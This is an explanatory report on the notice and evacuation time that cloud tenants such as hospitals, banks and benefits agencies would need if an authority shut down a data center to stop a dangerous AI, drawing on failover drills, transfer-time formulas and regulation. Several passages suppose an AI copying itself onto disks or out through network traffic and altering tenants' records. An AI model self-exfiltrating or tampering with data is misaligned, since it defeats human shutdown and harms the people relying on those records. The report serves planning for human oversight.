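# How Much Notice Hospitals, Banks and Agencies Would Need Before a Cloud Data Center Is Deliberately Shut Down

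## What moving a tenant out of a data center involves

A cloud data center is a building full of servers that a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google rents to many organisations at once. Each organisation that runs software or stores data there is a tenant. A tenant is critical if an outage of its systems would endanger life, payments or essential public services.

Governments now face the question of whether anyone could quickly switch off a dangerous AI system running in a data center. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, compare such a switch to the emergency stops in refineries and chemical plants. But cutting power to a shared data center would also halt every other tenant in it. British MPs have seen a proposal for a power to shut down data centers or only the AI systems in them, which the campaign group ControlAI published as *Alex Sobel's amendment*.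 The government has rejected calls for such a switch, according to Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. In the United States, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough today. They think a power cut would be most wanted against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that someone can identify.

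Suppose an authority decides to shut down a data center that hosts systems for a hospital, a bank and a benefits agency. Notice is the time the authority gives these tenants between the warning and the shutdown. Evacuation time is how long each tenant needs, from the warning, to get its service running safely somewhere else. It depends mainly on what the tenant had already prepared, sometimes years earlier.

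### One zone or a whole region

An availability zone is one data center, or several close together, with its own power and network. A region is a group of one provider's zones in the same area. According to *Availability Zones*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the zones in a region are up to about 100 km apart. That is far enough apart that a single flood or power failure should not reach two of them, but close enough for synchronous copying, in which the system writes each change in both places before confirming it.

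A tenant that already runs in several zones can keep operating if one shuts down, because it can still access its data, accounts and encryption keys. If the whole region shuts down, the tenant needs a working copy of its systems in another region, possibly in another country. Similarly, AWS (2025) says that backups may be enough to cover the loss of one data center for a well-built service spread over several zones, but that the loss of a region calls for a second site.

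The distance between zones protects tenants from accidents, which tend to be local, but not from a shutdown order. If investigators find the AI in three buildings, the authority may close all three, including the neighbouring zone a tenant was counting on as a backup. Many tenants also don't know which building their systems are in, because providers pool their machines and usually let customers choose a country or region but not a particular server. A warning that gives a street address is therefore of little use until the provider has worked out whose systems are there.

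### From the warning to the cutover

Evacuation time starts when someone at the tenant receives the warning and believes it, which can take longer than expected. A hospital that rents its records system from a software company is an indirect tenant, so the warning has to pass through that company. Someone must also rule out a hoax, since a forged shutdown order would be an easy way to trick a bank into shutting down its own systems.

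People then have to decide whether to declare a disaster. AWS points out that an organisation aiming to recover within one hour must use part of that hour to notify staff, escalate, weigh the information and make the declaration. It adds that managers may decline to declare a disaster because the plan is inadequate or because they doubt that it will work. Their doubt is often reasonable, because failover, the switching of a service to a copy that already exists elsewhere, can itself cause an outage. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) described real opportunities to practise failover as "few and far between". A bank may be better placed than a hospital if its regulator requires an exit plan, which is a written plan for leaving a provider, including at short notice.

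Next, any tenant whose data must stay in a given country needs legal permission to move. AWS notes that it has only one region in some places. A benefits agency in such a place could lawfully move to another zone in the same region, but if the whole region closed, it would need a different provider or a waiver from the rule.

The tenant also needs machines to move to. Providers cap how much each customer may run in a region, and AWS warns that the cap in the second region may be too low, or that a backup site that could carry the load when last tested may no longer be able to. A shutdown would make this worse because every displaced tenant would request nearby machines within the same few hours, which doesn't happen when one company runs a drill on its own.

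The most familiar step in moving a tenant is copying its data. Providers usually charge for egress, the transfer of data out of their networks, although the three largest promised in 2024 to waive the fee for departing customers. Large stores of data are slow and costly to move, so applications tend to stay near them, an effect known as data gravity.

Besides moving its data, the tenant has to rebuild its servers, its network links, and the rules about who may log in and what they may do. It can do much of this automatically if it keeps its configuration as "infrastructure as code", files from which software can recreate the whole set-up. AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud* warns that restoring in another region without such files may be complex and slow. Amazon's backup tool records a server's network, security group and access role, but it uses those records only when it restores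 the server into the same region.

Encryption keys are easy to forget. AWS offers keys that work in several regions, but a customer cannot convert an existing single-region key into a multi-region one and has to re-encrypt the data under a new key. AWS never copies keys to another region unless asked, and it does not automatically copy a key's access rules with it. If the old region shuts down first, any data still encrypted under a key that exists only there is unreadable until the region comes back. Amazon's replication service for stored files (replication is continuous copying while the service runs) avoids this by re-encrypting the files' keys for the destination region as it copies.

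Someone has to check the new system before anyone relies on it, and how long that takes depends on how much harm a mistake could do. *A practical cyberattack contingency plan for radiation oncology* describes a cancer department at the University of Maryland that treats about 250 patients a day. The department reports that a physicist needs 10 to 15 minutes to verify each patient's data on a backup system, and that reconfiguring each treatment console takes about an hour. Verifying the data for all 250 patients would take 42 to 63 hours of work. The department still expects to resume treatment after about two hours, presumably because it can verify patients in the order they arrive.

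Outside partners may want their own checks. ASPR TRACIE's *Information Technology Failures/Cyber Incidents*, guidance from the US health department's emergency preparedness service, estimates that the independent testing needed before a hospital can reconnect to purchasing and billing systems takes days to weeks. That estimate is for cyberattacks, where partners fear infection, but an insurer might well ask for the same testing from a hospital whose records were in the same building as a misbehaving AI.

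The last step is the cutover, when users are sent to the new location and the old one stops taking changes. This can be quick for a tenant with an up-to-date copy of its database elsewhere. AWS says most such copies can become the main database within a few minutes, and in under one minute for one of its products.

Several of these steps can run side by side. A tenant can look for machines while its lawyers seek permission, and rebuild its configuration while the data copies. It can even start copying before its managers have decided to leave, since a spare copy does little harm if the warning proves false. Other steps have to wait. Data that may not leave the country cannot move before permission arrives, a full check needs both the data and the configuration in place, and the final changes cannot be copied until the old site stops accepting new ones. Roughly, then:

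evacuation time = warning + decision + the longer of (permission + copying) and (finding capacity + rebuilding) + checking + cutover

In an invented example, the warning takes 1 hour, the decision 2, permission 4, copying 20, securing capacity 3, rebuilding 12, checking 6 and the cutover 1. Permission and copying take 24 hours in total, while capacity and rebuilding take 15 hours in parallel, so the whole move takes 34 hours. A connection twice as fast cuts copying to 10 hours, but the move still takes 25 hours because capacity and rebuilding now take longer than permission and copying.

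### Four levels of preparation

Tenants can do most of the steps in advance, but they differ greatly in how many they have done. AWS sorts customers' arrangements into four strategies. Two of them keep current data at a second site, where the servers are either switched off ("pilot light") or already running at reduced size ("warm standby"). The table combines these two into one level and adds a level for tenants with nothing at another site. The times are planning figures, not measurements, from AWS's *Defining your DR strategy* ("DR" is disaster recovery).

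| Level of preparation | Already in place elsewhere | Left to do after the warning | AWS's figure for the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live second site | A full copy that serves users every day | Steer all users to it and confirm that it can carry the load | Zero or near zero |
| Standby site | Current data, with servers off or running at reduced size | Start or enlarge the servers, promote the database, redirect users | Minutes to tens of minutes |
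| Remote backups only | Copies of the data, typically hours old | Obtain machines, rebuild the configuration, restore the data, check, redirect users | Under 24 hours |
| Everything in one site | Nothing | Every step, including copying the data out while the site still has power | None given |

A second site helps a tenant only if it is outside the building or region that the authority is closing. A tenant with a live copy in another zone of the same region belongs in the top row if the authority closes one building, but in the bottom row if it closes the whole region.

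The figures also assume that the recovery plan works. AWS says that, in its experience, recovery works only if the organisation tests it frequently. A tenant restoring remote backups also depends on the provider's control plane, the system that creates and changes resources. AWS says control planes are typically designed for lower availability than the systems that keep existing services running.

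An AI emergency could also change the ranking, because replication copies corrupted data along with good data. If the AI might have altered tenants' records, the bank with a live second site may have two corrupted copies, and it will need a backup made before the tampering could have begun. It would then have to do much of the restoring and checking that the second site was meant to make unnecessary.

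### Recovery objectives

Organisations set two targets when they prepare for an outage. The recovery time objective is the longest outage they plan to accept. The recovery point objective is the largest amount of recent data, measured in time, that they plan to risk losing.

Southeast Iowa Regional Medical Center, a mostly rural hospital, aimed to restore its patient records system within 12 hours of a failure and to lose no more than the last 4 hours of data. AWS reports, in a case study of its own product, that a new standby site cut these figures to 4 hours and 2 hours. Setting up and testing the site took six weeks, for 61 servers and 14 terabytes of data. The hospital was moving copies off its own premises and was under no threat at the time, but the six weeks give some idea of how much work a standby site would save on the day of a shutdown.

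A recovery time objective limits the length of an outage, which starts when service stops, whereas evacuation time starts at the warning, while the old site may still be working normally. A tenant with a week's notice could spend six days moving and be offline for ten minutes. The two periods also end at different points. Under Ohio State University's definition, recovery time ends when technicians hand the system back, before staff have validated the data and typed in what they wrote on paper. It also excludes the time needed to restore the network or the central login. A hospital with a four-hour objective may therefore need much more than four hours before its doctors can rely on the records.

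### Stopping without moving

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists three stopgaps for a disrupted computer system: relocating it, recovering it on other equipment, or doing the work by hand. A tenant that cannot relocate in time can still use the notice to shut its systems down cleanly and save their latest data before the power goes off, then work by hand until the systems are back.

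*Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes how Severance Hospital in Seoul shut down its main system for a planned upgrade in August 2023. The hospital scheduled the shutdown for 2 a.m. on a Sunday, trained its staff, switched them to a read-only copy of the records and refreshed the patient list just before the main system went down. It had 1,936 inpatients and four emergency operations under way at the time. Over about 90 minutes, doctors issued 22 prescriptions through a stopgap tool, which took an average of 19 minutes each to carry out. The tool ran on Microsoft's cloud, so the hospital still needed a working data center elsewhere during the shutdown.

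Longer downtime is harder to manage. ASPR TRACIE advises hospitals to keep enough paper forms for 48 hours. It also advises them to consider copying key information from the read-only records onto paper if they expect to be down for about six hours or more, because those records become less useful as patients' conditions change. Some hospitals already print patient summaries before storms and software upgrades. An hour's warning would probably be enough to print the summaries, but it would not help with moving 14 terabytes to a site that does not exist yet.

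An orderly stop is good enough only if the shutdown is reversible. If the power comes back in two days and the disks are intact, the benefits agency has a backlog and some angry claimants. If the authority destroys the machines or seals the building indefinitely, the agency loses whatever it has not copied out, so it should spend its notice copying data elsewhere, even if nothing can run on that data for weeks. The authority may not know which kind of shutdown it is ordering, because it may be unable to tell at the start whether the AI has left copies of itself on the disks. Tenants would then have to choose between printing patient lists and copying databases without knowing how long the shutdown will last, so the warning should include at least a rough estimate of its duration.

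## How long the data alone takes to move

A tenant that keeps all its data at one site has to copy it out before the power goes off. The amount of data and the speed of the connection set the minimum time this takes.

### Size divided by speed

If D is the amount of data and B is the usable bandwidth, meaning the rate at which data actually reaches the other end, then the copying time T is

T = D / B

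Storage is measured in bytes and bandwidth in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. A hospital with 20 terabytes (TB) of core patient records has 160 trillion bits to move. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second (Gbps), that takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The table gives times for other sizes and speeds. All four data sets are illustrative. The bank has 10 million accounts, each with 1,000 transactions a year, and it keeps 1 kilobyte per transaction for seven years.

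| Illustrative data set | Size | At 1 Gbps | At 10 Gbps | At 100 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's core records | 20 TB | 1.9 days | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| Bank's transaction history | 70 TB | 6.5 days | 16 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Hospital's imaging archive | 500 TB | 46 days | 4.6 days | 11 hours |
| Large file store | 5,000 TB (5 petabytes) | 463 days | 46 days | 4.6 days |

The first row is close to at least one real hospital, Southeast Iowa Regional Medical Center, which had 14 TB of data. Copying that much at 10 Gbps would take about 3 hours, so almost all of the six weeks the hospital spent on its standby site went on other work. Real figures for imaging archives and banks' core systems are harder to find, and those rows could be several times too high or too low for any particular tenant.

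A speed of 10 Gbps is plausible for a well-connected organisation. AWS says a single task in DataSync, its online copying service, can fill a link of that size. Faster links exist, but a tenant has to arrange them. The software company 37signals got a 100 Gbps connection within days for its move out of Amazon's cloud, but a tenant with one day's notice couldn't wait that long.

That move also provides a check on the formula. In 37signals' *Moving Mountains of Data off S3*, the programmer Jeremy Daer says that the company copied about 5 petabytes over the 100 Gbps link in under ten days. The formula gives 4.6 days, so the copy took at most about twice as long as predicted, with a team that had rehearsed on smaller applications and written its own copying software. Daer adds that checking the copy took as much work as making it. A tenant doing this for the first time, with a deadline, would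 probably overrun the formula's estimate by more.

### Data that keeps changing

A hospital goes on admitting patients while its data moves. If its systems write new data at a rate w, the connection has to carry the original data plus everything written during the copy, so BT = D + wT. Rearranging gives

T = D / (B − w)

The copying software works in rounds, with each round copying the data that arrived during the previous one. Suppose the 500 TB imaging archive takes in new data at 1 Gbps and has a 10 Gbps connection. The first round takes 4.6 days, during which 50 TB of new images arrive. Copying those takes 11 hours, during which another 5 TB arrive. The next round takes a little over an hour, and the rounds keep getting shorter until the job finishes, after 5.1 days in total. If new data arrived at 9 Gbps, the job would take 46 days, and at 10 Gbps it would never finish.

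The tenant can stop making changes to its data at any point, work on paper while one last round copies the remaining changes, and then switch to the copy. In the example, if the radiology department stops after the second round, it can't enter new records for about an hour. A tenant whose data changes as fast as it can copy has to do this, because the copy can't catch up while changes continue.

An application can also save each new file in both places from the start, as 37signals' did, but someone has to modify it first. The tenant then doesn't need repeated rounds of copying. If the application still runs in the old building, however, the new files use the same connection and the formula does not change.

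### Many small files

Storage services limit the number of requests they answer as well as the amount of data they send. Amazon's main file storage service, S3, can handle at least 5,500 reads or 3,500 writes per second for each "partitioned prefix", according to AWS's *Best practices design patterns*. A prefix is, roughly, a group of files whose names begin the same way. Copying a file takes at least one read, so N files at r requests per second need at least

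T = N / r

Reading five billion files at 5,500 reads a second takes about 10.5 days, however fast the connection is. If the destination is a similar store that accepts 3,500 writes a second, copying them takes 16.5 days.

The average file size determines which limit a tenant hits first. At 5,500 files a second, files averaging more than about 0.23 megabytes fill a 10 Gbps link, and files averaging more than about 2.3 megabytes fill a 100 Gbps link. A single uncompressed CT image of 512 by 512 pixels takes up about half a megabyte. A 500 TB archive that stored each image as its own file would hold a billion files, which would take 2.1 days to read. That doesn't matter at 10 Gbps, where the transfer takes 4.6 days anyway. But a hospital with a 100 Gbps link would need 2.1 days, rather than the 11 hours it would take if the link were the only limit.

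Spreading the files over more prefixes raises the limit. With ten prefixes, it rises to 55,000 reads a second, and the five billion files take about 25 hours. AWS warns that S3 scales up gradually and may return "Slow Down" errors until it has adjusted. It advises customers who expect a spike above the limit to ask its support staff to set up the partitions. Daer points out that a moderately busy application may not face a really heavy load until the day its owner tries to copy everything out. 37signals avoided the problem with its largest stores because AWS had partitioned them when the company first moved to S3.

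Even listing the files to copy can be slow. According to Daer, listing billions of files one after another takes days, but software that uses the distribution of file names to list many parts of the store at once can finish in about 30 minutes.

### When everyone leaves at once

So far this section has assumed that tenants don't compete for bandwidth, but in a shutdown hundreds or thousands of them would be copying data out over the same network links. If n tenants of equal size share a total outbound capacity C, and each has its own connection of speed b, each can copy at the smaller of b and C/n. Copying an amount of data D therefore takes each tenant the larger of D/b and nD/C. Additional tenants don't increase the copying time until the shared links are full, after which it grows in proportion to the number of tenants leaving.

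New data slows the move further, because each tenant has to subtract w from its share of the exit capacity, which shrinks as more tenants move at once. The next table also uses invented numbers. It assumes a building with 1,000 Gbps of exit capacity, where every tenant has 20 TB of data and a 10 Gbps connection.

| Tenants leaving | Share of the exit for each | Time if the data is not changing | Time if each tenant writes 0.1 Gbps |
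|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 Gbps | 4.4 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 Gbps | 44 hours | 49 hours |
| 5,000 | 0.2 Gbps | 9.3 days | 18.5 days |
| 10,000 | 0.1 Gbps | 18.5 days | Never finishes |

Splitting the outgoing bandwidth evenly among tenants makes most of them wait longer than necessary. If 1,000 tenants copy at once, all of them, including the hospital, finish after 44 hours. If the provider instead let them copy in ten groups of 100, one group at a time, the first group would finish after 4.4 hours and the last after 44. Nobody would finish later than before, and the average would fall to about 24 hours. Critical tenants should go in the first group, so the provider would need to find out which tenants are critical before the emergency. To keep the AI from copying itself elsewhere, the authority may also want to inspect or restrict outgoing traffic, which would reduce C for everybody.

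The destination can also run out of capacity. AWS's *Elevated API issues and Launch Failures* (2026), part of its public log of service problems, records the failure of its United Arab Emirates region in March 2026 after drone strikes. At first only one of the region's three zones was down. About four hours after its first notice, AWS warned that increased demand in the other two could delay new servers, and that customers might have to retry or accept a different type of machine. When a second zone failed, customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region, and AWS later rationed them. Attempts to move data into or out of S3 also failed at high rates while AWS was urging customers to move.

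Only the first of those warnings is good evidence of crowding, because physical damage caused much of what followed. In a planned shutdown, the building would keep working until the notice period ended. Even so, losing one of the three zones strained the other two within hours. Fortune (2026) quotes Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, who thinks Amazon can absorb losing a single data center but that losing several in one zone could leave too little capacity for the work.

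Software can cause a rush for storage space even when no customer has decided to move. In a post-mortem of an older power failure, AWS describes how disk volumes that had lost one of their copies automatically searched for space to make another. So many did this at once that the zone ran out of spare capacity, and some customers' volumes got stuck.

A cloud region can run short of machines even without a disaster. Pingoru's *Capacity constraints in GCP us-central1 may delay or fail some task executions* (2026) reproduces an October 2026 notice from Astronomer, a company that runs scheduled data jobs for its customers. Astronomer reported that Google's us-central1 region was short of machines, so jobs could wait longer than usual and might fail if they waited too long. A tenant evacuating into that region that morning would have had to compete for those machines.

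A shortage of skilled staff would also slow the move, because tenants would all need the same support desks and the same few contractors who know a given hospital records system. If 1,000 tenants each need two hours from a pool of 50 engineers, the last ones are finished after 40 hours of round-the-clock work. A small clinic with 1 TB of data could wait as long as a tenant with far more.

### Data gravity

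The formulas take D as given, but a tenant must first decide what data to count in it. The idea of data gravity helps explain why that is difficult. Dave McCrory, then at the software company VMware, proposed the idea in a 2010 blog post, according to InfoQ's *Dave McCrory Unveils Initial Formula for Principle of Data Gravity* (2012). He compared a growing store of data to a planet, and in 2012 he published a formula for the data's pull and asked other engineers to help test it.

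Weisinger's *Data Gravity* quotes a passage in which McCrory attributes the attraction to latency (the delay before an answer arrives) and throughput. Latency matters here because a faster connection does not remove it. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, so a question and answer over 1,000 km take at least 10 milliseconds. Suppose that opening a patient's record takes 300 database lookups, each waiting for the one before. The record opens in 0.15 seconds if the database is in the same building and each lookup takes half a millisecond, but it takes at least 3 seconds if the database is 1,000 km away. That delay recurs for each of the many records a doctor opens in a shift.

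The application and its database have to move together, along with anything else that exchanges many small messages with them, such as the pharmacy system or the login service. D in the formula is the total size of that group. If the hospital's 20 TB of records can't be used without the 500 TB imaging archive, moving the records takes 4.8 days instead of 4.4 hours.

Egress fees, which cloud providers charge for moving data out, also give organizations a reason to keep their applications and data in the same cloud. *An economic model for Data Gravity* (2020) compares the storage and network costs of keeping the two together or in different clouds, and finds the effect substantial because egress fees are high. Few hospitals would worry about the fees during an emergency, but by then years of them may have encouraged hospitals to put everything in one place.

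Large files can be kept farther from an application than its databases can. *Our cloud spend in 2022* describes how 37signals ran its biggest product, Basecamp, and its databases on the company's own servers, while uploaded files stayed in S3 and search ran in Amazon's cloud. The company stored about 8 petabytes in Amazon's cloud in total. Users open attachments only occasionally and tolerate a short wait. A hospital leaving a data center could try the same split, moving its records first and fetching old scans from the original building while that building still has power. But a tenant with no servers in a building may still lose much of its service when the building closes, if its files are stored there. 37signals kept its files in two regions, which would have protected it from such a closure.

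### Sending the data by van

Cloud providers have long lent customers rugged storage devices for data too large to send over a network. Ukraine used them to move government data out of the country in 2022. Fewer are available now. Amazon's truck-sized version, Snowmobile, went out of service in April 2024, according to *AWS Snow Family*, a personal reference page. The suitcase-sized Snowball is closed to new customers, and AWS will end support for it in all its commercial regions on December 31, 2026. The alternatives AWS suggests are DataSync, devices from partner companies such as Seagate, and its Data Transfer Terminals, where customers bring their own disks. AWS describes the terminals as a way to upload data to its cloud, so they would not help a tenant trying to leave.

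Microsoft still offers its Data Box, a portable storage device, in sizes of 120 TB and 525 TB, and its *Quickstart* explains how to export data from the Azure cloud on one. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, notes that customers can send the data to their own premises or to another cloud. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial*, the main reason for such an order is to restore a backup after a customer's own storage has been compromised. A shutdown would instead affect Microsoft's data center, where staff would be filling devices for many customers at once shortly before leaving the building.

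A device holding 525 TB that spends 24 hours in a van moves data at an average of 49 Gbps during that time. Loading and unloading it at 100 Gbps take about 12 hours each, so the whole process takes about 47 hours. Sending the same data over a 10 Gbps connection takes about 117 hours. Shipping is therefore faster only if an empty device is ready within about 70 hours of the order. Shipping also requires a fast connection at the destination. Microsoft recommends 100 Gbps and says that 10 or 1 Gbps will work more slowly, but at 10 Gbps, unloading alone takes as long as sending the data over the network.

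Shipping the data on a storage device requires the old building to have power only during loading. Once the device is full, the authority can cut the electricity before the device reaches its destination. A tenant that wants to save its archive and can wait a few days to use it could therefore manage with about 12 hours' notice, plus the time the empty device takes to arrive. Guards would have to let the loaded device leave, and they might reasonably want to check whether it holds anything besides the archive.

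### Copying only what the next week needs

Most of a tenant's data is historical. Suppose the hospital's 20 TB of records cover a million patients, at 20 megabytes each, and the hospital expects to treat 5,500 of them in the coming week. Those patients' records come to 110 gigabytes (GB). Any of the million might arrive at the emergency department, so the hospital also wants a short summary of every patient's allergies, medicines and diagnoses. At 100 kilobytes each, the summaries add 100 GB. Moving both sets of data at 10 Gbps takes about 3 minutes. Adding 2 GB of recent scans for each of the 5,500 patients brings the total to about 2.5 hours, compared with 4.8 days for all the hospital's data.

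The bank gains even more from selecting data. Current balances and account details for 10 million customers, at 10 kilobytes each, come to 100 GB, and a week of transactions adds about 190 GB. Copying both takes 4 minutes, compared with 16 hours for the full history. Selecting data also reduces congestion. If each of the 1,000 tenants sharing the 1,000 Gbps exit cut its load from 20 TB to 200 GB, they would all finish in 27 minutes instead of 44 hours.

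When nobody is sure how long the power will last, a tenant facing a shutdown should copy its data in order of importance per terabyte. If the authority then cuts the power early, the tenant will have several complete small data sets rather than 60% of a large one. 37signals started with its most important applications, which also had the most data, to leave the most time for dealing with surprises. That order made sense because the company had weeks to spare.

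Extracting 5,500 records from a database is difficult because the records refer to one another, and the application may not start with most of its tables missing. A partial copy is more likely to work as a readable extract, like the read-only records that Severance Hospital's staff used during its planned upgrade. Doctors can use such an extract to look up a patient's allergies, but not to order a drug. An extract helps the bank less, because it can't process payments with only a list of balances. It will need working software at the destination before the 4-minute copy is of much use to its customers.

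Someone also has to write and test the query that selects the right data. Doing that for the first time after the warning could easily take longer than copying the 20 TB. A hospital that already ran the extract every night and stored the result in another region would only have to copy the changes since the last run.

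## Failover drills, recovery tests and exit plans

A tenant whose data is already at another site still has to start its software there, redirect its users and check whether everything works together. Several technology companies have timed this by deliberately moving all their users out of a data center or region. Their times are close to the best case for any tenant, because they had prepared for years and already paid for the spare machines.

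### Technology companies

In the winter of 2012, a fault in an AWS service caused a seven-hour outage at the video service Netflix by stopping traffic from reaching its systems in the US-East region. *How Netflix does failovers in 7 minutes flat* (Ramanujam, 2018) describes how the company then spread to three AWS regions and reserved enough capacity to survive the loss of one. To leave a region, engineers enlarge the services in the other two, forward a growing share of the traffic to them, and finally change the DNS records (the internet's address book) so that users' devices connect to those regions directly.

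At first, evacuating a region took Netflix about 45 minutes on a good day. Engineers spent about 35 of those minutes waiting for the other regions to add capacity. AWS could supply machines within minutes, but Netflix's software took longer to start and warm up. The company then began keeping idle copies of each service running on its reserved capacity. Engineers could add these to the live service in about four minutes, which cut the evacuation to seven minutes.

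The reserve is the expensive part. Suppose a company has n regions of equal size and wants to survive the loss of k of them. The remaining n − k regions have to carry the whole load, so as a share of its normal load the company needs

spare capacity = k / (n − k)

A service running in three regions needs 50% more capacity than normal to survive losing one region, and 200% more to survive losing two. Netflix can probably manage the loss of one with slightly less than 50%, because its regions are busiest at different hours. But Ramanujam says Netflix can evacuate only one region at a time, so an order closing two would leave it short of capacity. A hospital with two sites needs 100% more to survive losing one, unless it accepts a reduced service at the second.

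Facebook had a harder problem, because hundreds of its services depended on one another and it had to move them in the right order. *Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2018) describes the software Facebook built to do this. The software follows a "runbook", a list of tasks showing which ones must wait for others. The runbook for moving all user-facing traffic out of one data center had 79 tasks and 109 dependencies. In a real disaster, Facebook moved its main web traffic out of a data center in 10 minutes, all user-facing traffic in 40 minutes and the traffic of every service, including internal ones, in 110 minutes. Doing the same tasks one after another would have taken about 11.5 hours.

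Facebook's first tests took more than 10 hours, even though they covered only its web servers. Engineers kept discovering undocumented dependencies. In one test they restored web traffic before a service it needed, and users' requests produced errors for more than five hours until someone restored that service too. On another occasion, after a network failure, copying resumed at more than ten times its usual rate and crowded out other services. Facebook later limited how much of the network each service could use.

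The company runs these "drain tests" every week, and the data center stays connected and powered throughout. In stricter quarterly "storm tests", engineers also stop copying any data and cut the data center off from the network, which comes closer to a shutdown.

Dropbox is a better model for a bank because it depended heavily on one place for years. It could serve customers' files from several data centers at once, but it served the metadata, the records of which files each user has, from San Jose, California, with copies elsewhere. Hardson-Hurley, Delinger and Pham (2022) say in *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness* that an attempt to serve the metadata from several places at once had stalled by 2017. The company settled for a standby site.

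In May 2020 a script failed halfway through a failover and took Dropbox offline for 47 minutes. The company then created a dedicated team of seven, which rewrote the software and practised failovers every month. During 2021 the team cut the downtime in each failover from 8 or 9 minutes to 4 or 5, and it eventually ran the service from the standby site for more than a month. On November 18, 2021, staff unplugged the network fibre at all three of Dropbox's San Jose buildings for 30 minutes, and users noticed nothing. The test followed more than a year of work by the team and more than six years of work across the company.

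An earlier Dropbox rehearsal in Dallas had failed. The company had two buildings there and unplugged one, assuming the other could run alone. Staff ended the test after about four minutes because services in the second building relied on storage gateways in the first. A few weeks later they shut off the gateways, redirected the remaining traffic and unplugged both buildings without trouble. To spare tenants next door, an authority might close only the building that contains the AI, but a tenant using both buildings could find that harder to handle than losing the whole site.

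Dropbox's plan also assumes some notice. The copy of its metadata in the other region is always a few transactions behind, so the company planned for a disaster in which the main site still works but may soon fail. If the power goes off without warning, those transactions are lost, so even the best-prepared tenants would benefit from a few minutes' notice.

Companies that prepare their customers' services for an outage can overlook the tools engineers use to repair those services. After another data center outage, Dropbox found that its new logging system, which records what its software is doing, had to run in several regions, according to Grafana Labs' *How Dropbox rebuilt its logging stack with Grafana Loki*.

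### Hospitals

Hospitals publish recovery times for their electronic records, but many of these are targets or claims. LCMC Health (2025), a hospital group in Louisiana, says it can start its standby copy in Amazon's cloud in under 20 minutes. CalvertHealth, a community hospital in Maryland, used to aim for 48 to 72 hours, according to AWS's *CalvertHealth Improves EHR Resilience and Cuts Recovery Time with Amazon Web Services*. Neither figure was measured in a drill. Both organizations were planning for the loss of the same kind of system, so the difference mainly shows how much the level of preparation matters.

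The hospital group MediSys ran its live records system on its cloud standby for three weeks. AWS, which sells the service, reports that the standby had fewer errors and responded faster than the group's own data center. This is good evidence that the standby could handle ordinary use, but it doesn't show how fast MediSys could switch to it in an emergency, because the group had copied millions of records and its medical images there beforehand.

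Some hospitals now have to practise recovery because Epic, a large supplier of patient record software, requires tests. Optum's *Disaster Recovery Exercise Standards* sets out a repeatable drill for moving an Epic system from one of Microsoft's cloud regions to another. A hospital would have to do almost exactly this if an authority closed a whole region, provided the second region had room.

The Cleveland Clinic, a large medical center in Ohio, says in *Recovery Readiness Maintains Patient Care, Safety* that it can restore 200 critical applications within eight hours of declaring an emergency. It took two years to reach that point. The eight hours do not include the warning or the time taken to decide to declare an emergency. Fifty staff practise restoring data four times a year, and 500 take part in an annual test of every application. Many smaller hospitals could not spare 500 people for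 a drill.

The number 200 also shows how much a test of the patient records alone leaves out. The cancer department at the University of Maryland, for example, uses a separate system to plan and deliver radiotherapy. According to *A practical cyberattack contingency plan for radiation oncology*, each of its five clinics keeps a backup server on site. Each server copies the files of all current patients from the data center daily, which takes about an hour and a half, and its clinic's new treatment records hourly. After a failure, staff need about 10 minutes to load each patient onto the backup system, or about 42 hours of work for 250 patients, and a physicist then checks the data. A shutdown would do less harm to this department than to most because its backup is in the clinic, but a successful failover of the hospital's main records would not help it.

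Recovery goes less well in real outages than in drills. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found signs of disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals by scanning their internet connections. Of the services whose recovery the researchers could time, 58% were back within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than 48. These hospitals still had their machines and data and needed only to repair the software. A hospital without a second site would take longer to recover from a shutdown.

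Even an outage of a few hours can do serious harm, so planners cannot safely assume that a recovery time of that length is harmless. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* summarises 20 years of Dutch records, which contain 39 computer failures that disrupted emergency care. Staff fixed 36 of them within hours, yet all 39 closed an emergency department, and 69% also stopped operations. The records left out failures that did not affect emergency care, so they do not measure how often outages disrupt it.

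### Banks

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical functions. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2025), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has published a non-binding guide on how it thinks banks should apply the law to cloud outsourcing.

The ECB distinguishes continuity plans, which keep a service going in the short term, from exit plans, which do so in the long term. If an authority gave a bank six hours' notice, the bank would therefore need its continuity plan first. The exit plan would become useful over the following weeks if the data center was not coming back.

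The guide says a cloud provider can technically cut off any customer at any time, in a way that leaves neither the bank nor another provider able to resume the service. The ECB advises banks to prepare for this and to keep access to the data they would need. It also says a sudden loss of the cloud should not keep a critical function offline for longer than the bank has decided it can tolerate. Two synchronised data centers in the same place may not be enough, and a second provider counts as a backup only if the two providers do not share data centers. A bank that pays two cloud companies could still lose both services if both companies rent space in the building that the authority closes.

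Testing standards are less demanding for exit plans than for continuity plans. DORA requires banks to test recovery at least once a year, and the ECB suggests that these tests include the loss of a whole site or region. For exit plans, the ECB recommends at least an in-depth "desktop review", in which people who understand the technology go through the plan on paper. It also wants banks to estimate how much data they would have to move and how long that would take, check that they have enough skilled staff, and practise the most critical steps from time to time.

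A desktop review can find a missing contract or an impossible copying time. It is less likely to find a hidden dependency like the one that spoiled Dropbox's test in Dallas, because reviewers share the planners' mistaken assumptions. Veeraraghavan and colleagues found that moving real traffic revealed dependencies more reliably than studying logs did. The ECB (2026) has since reported that some banks are behind even on continuity planning, and is sending inspectors to check.

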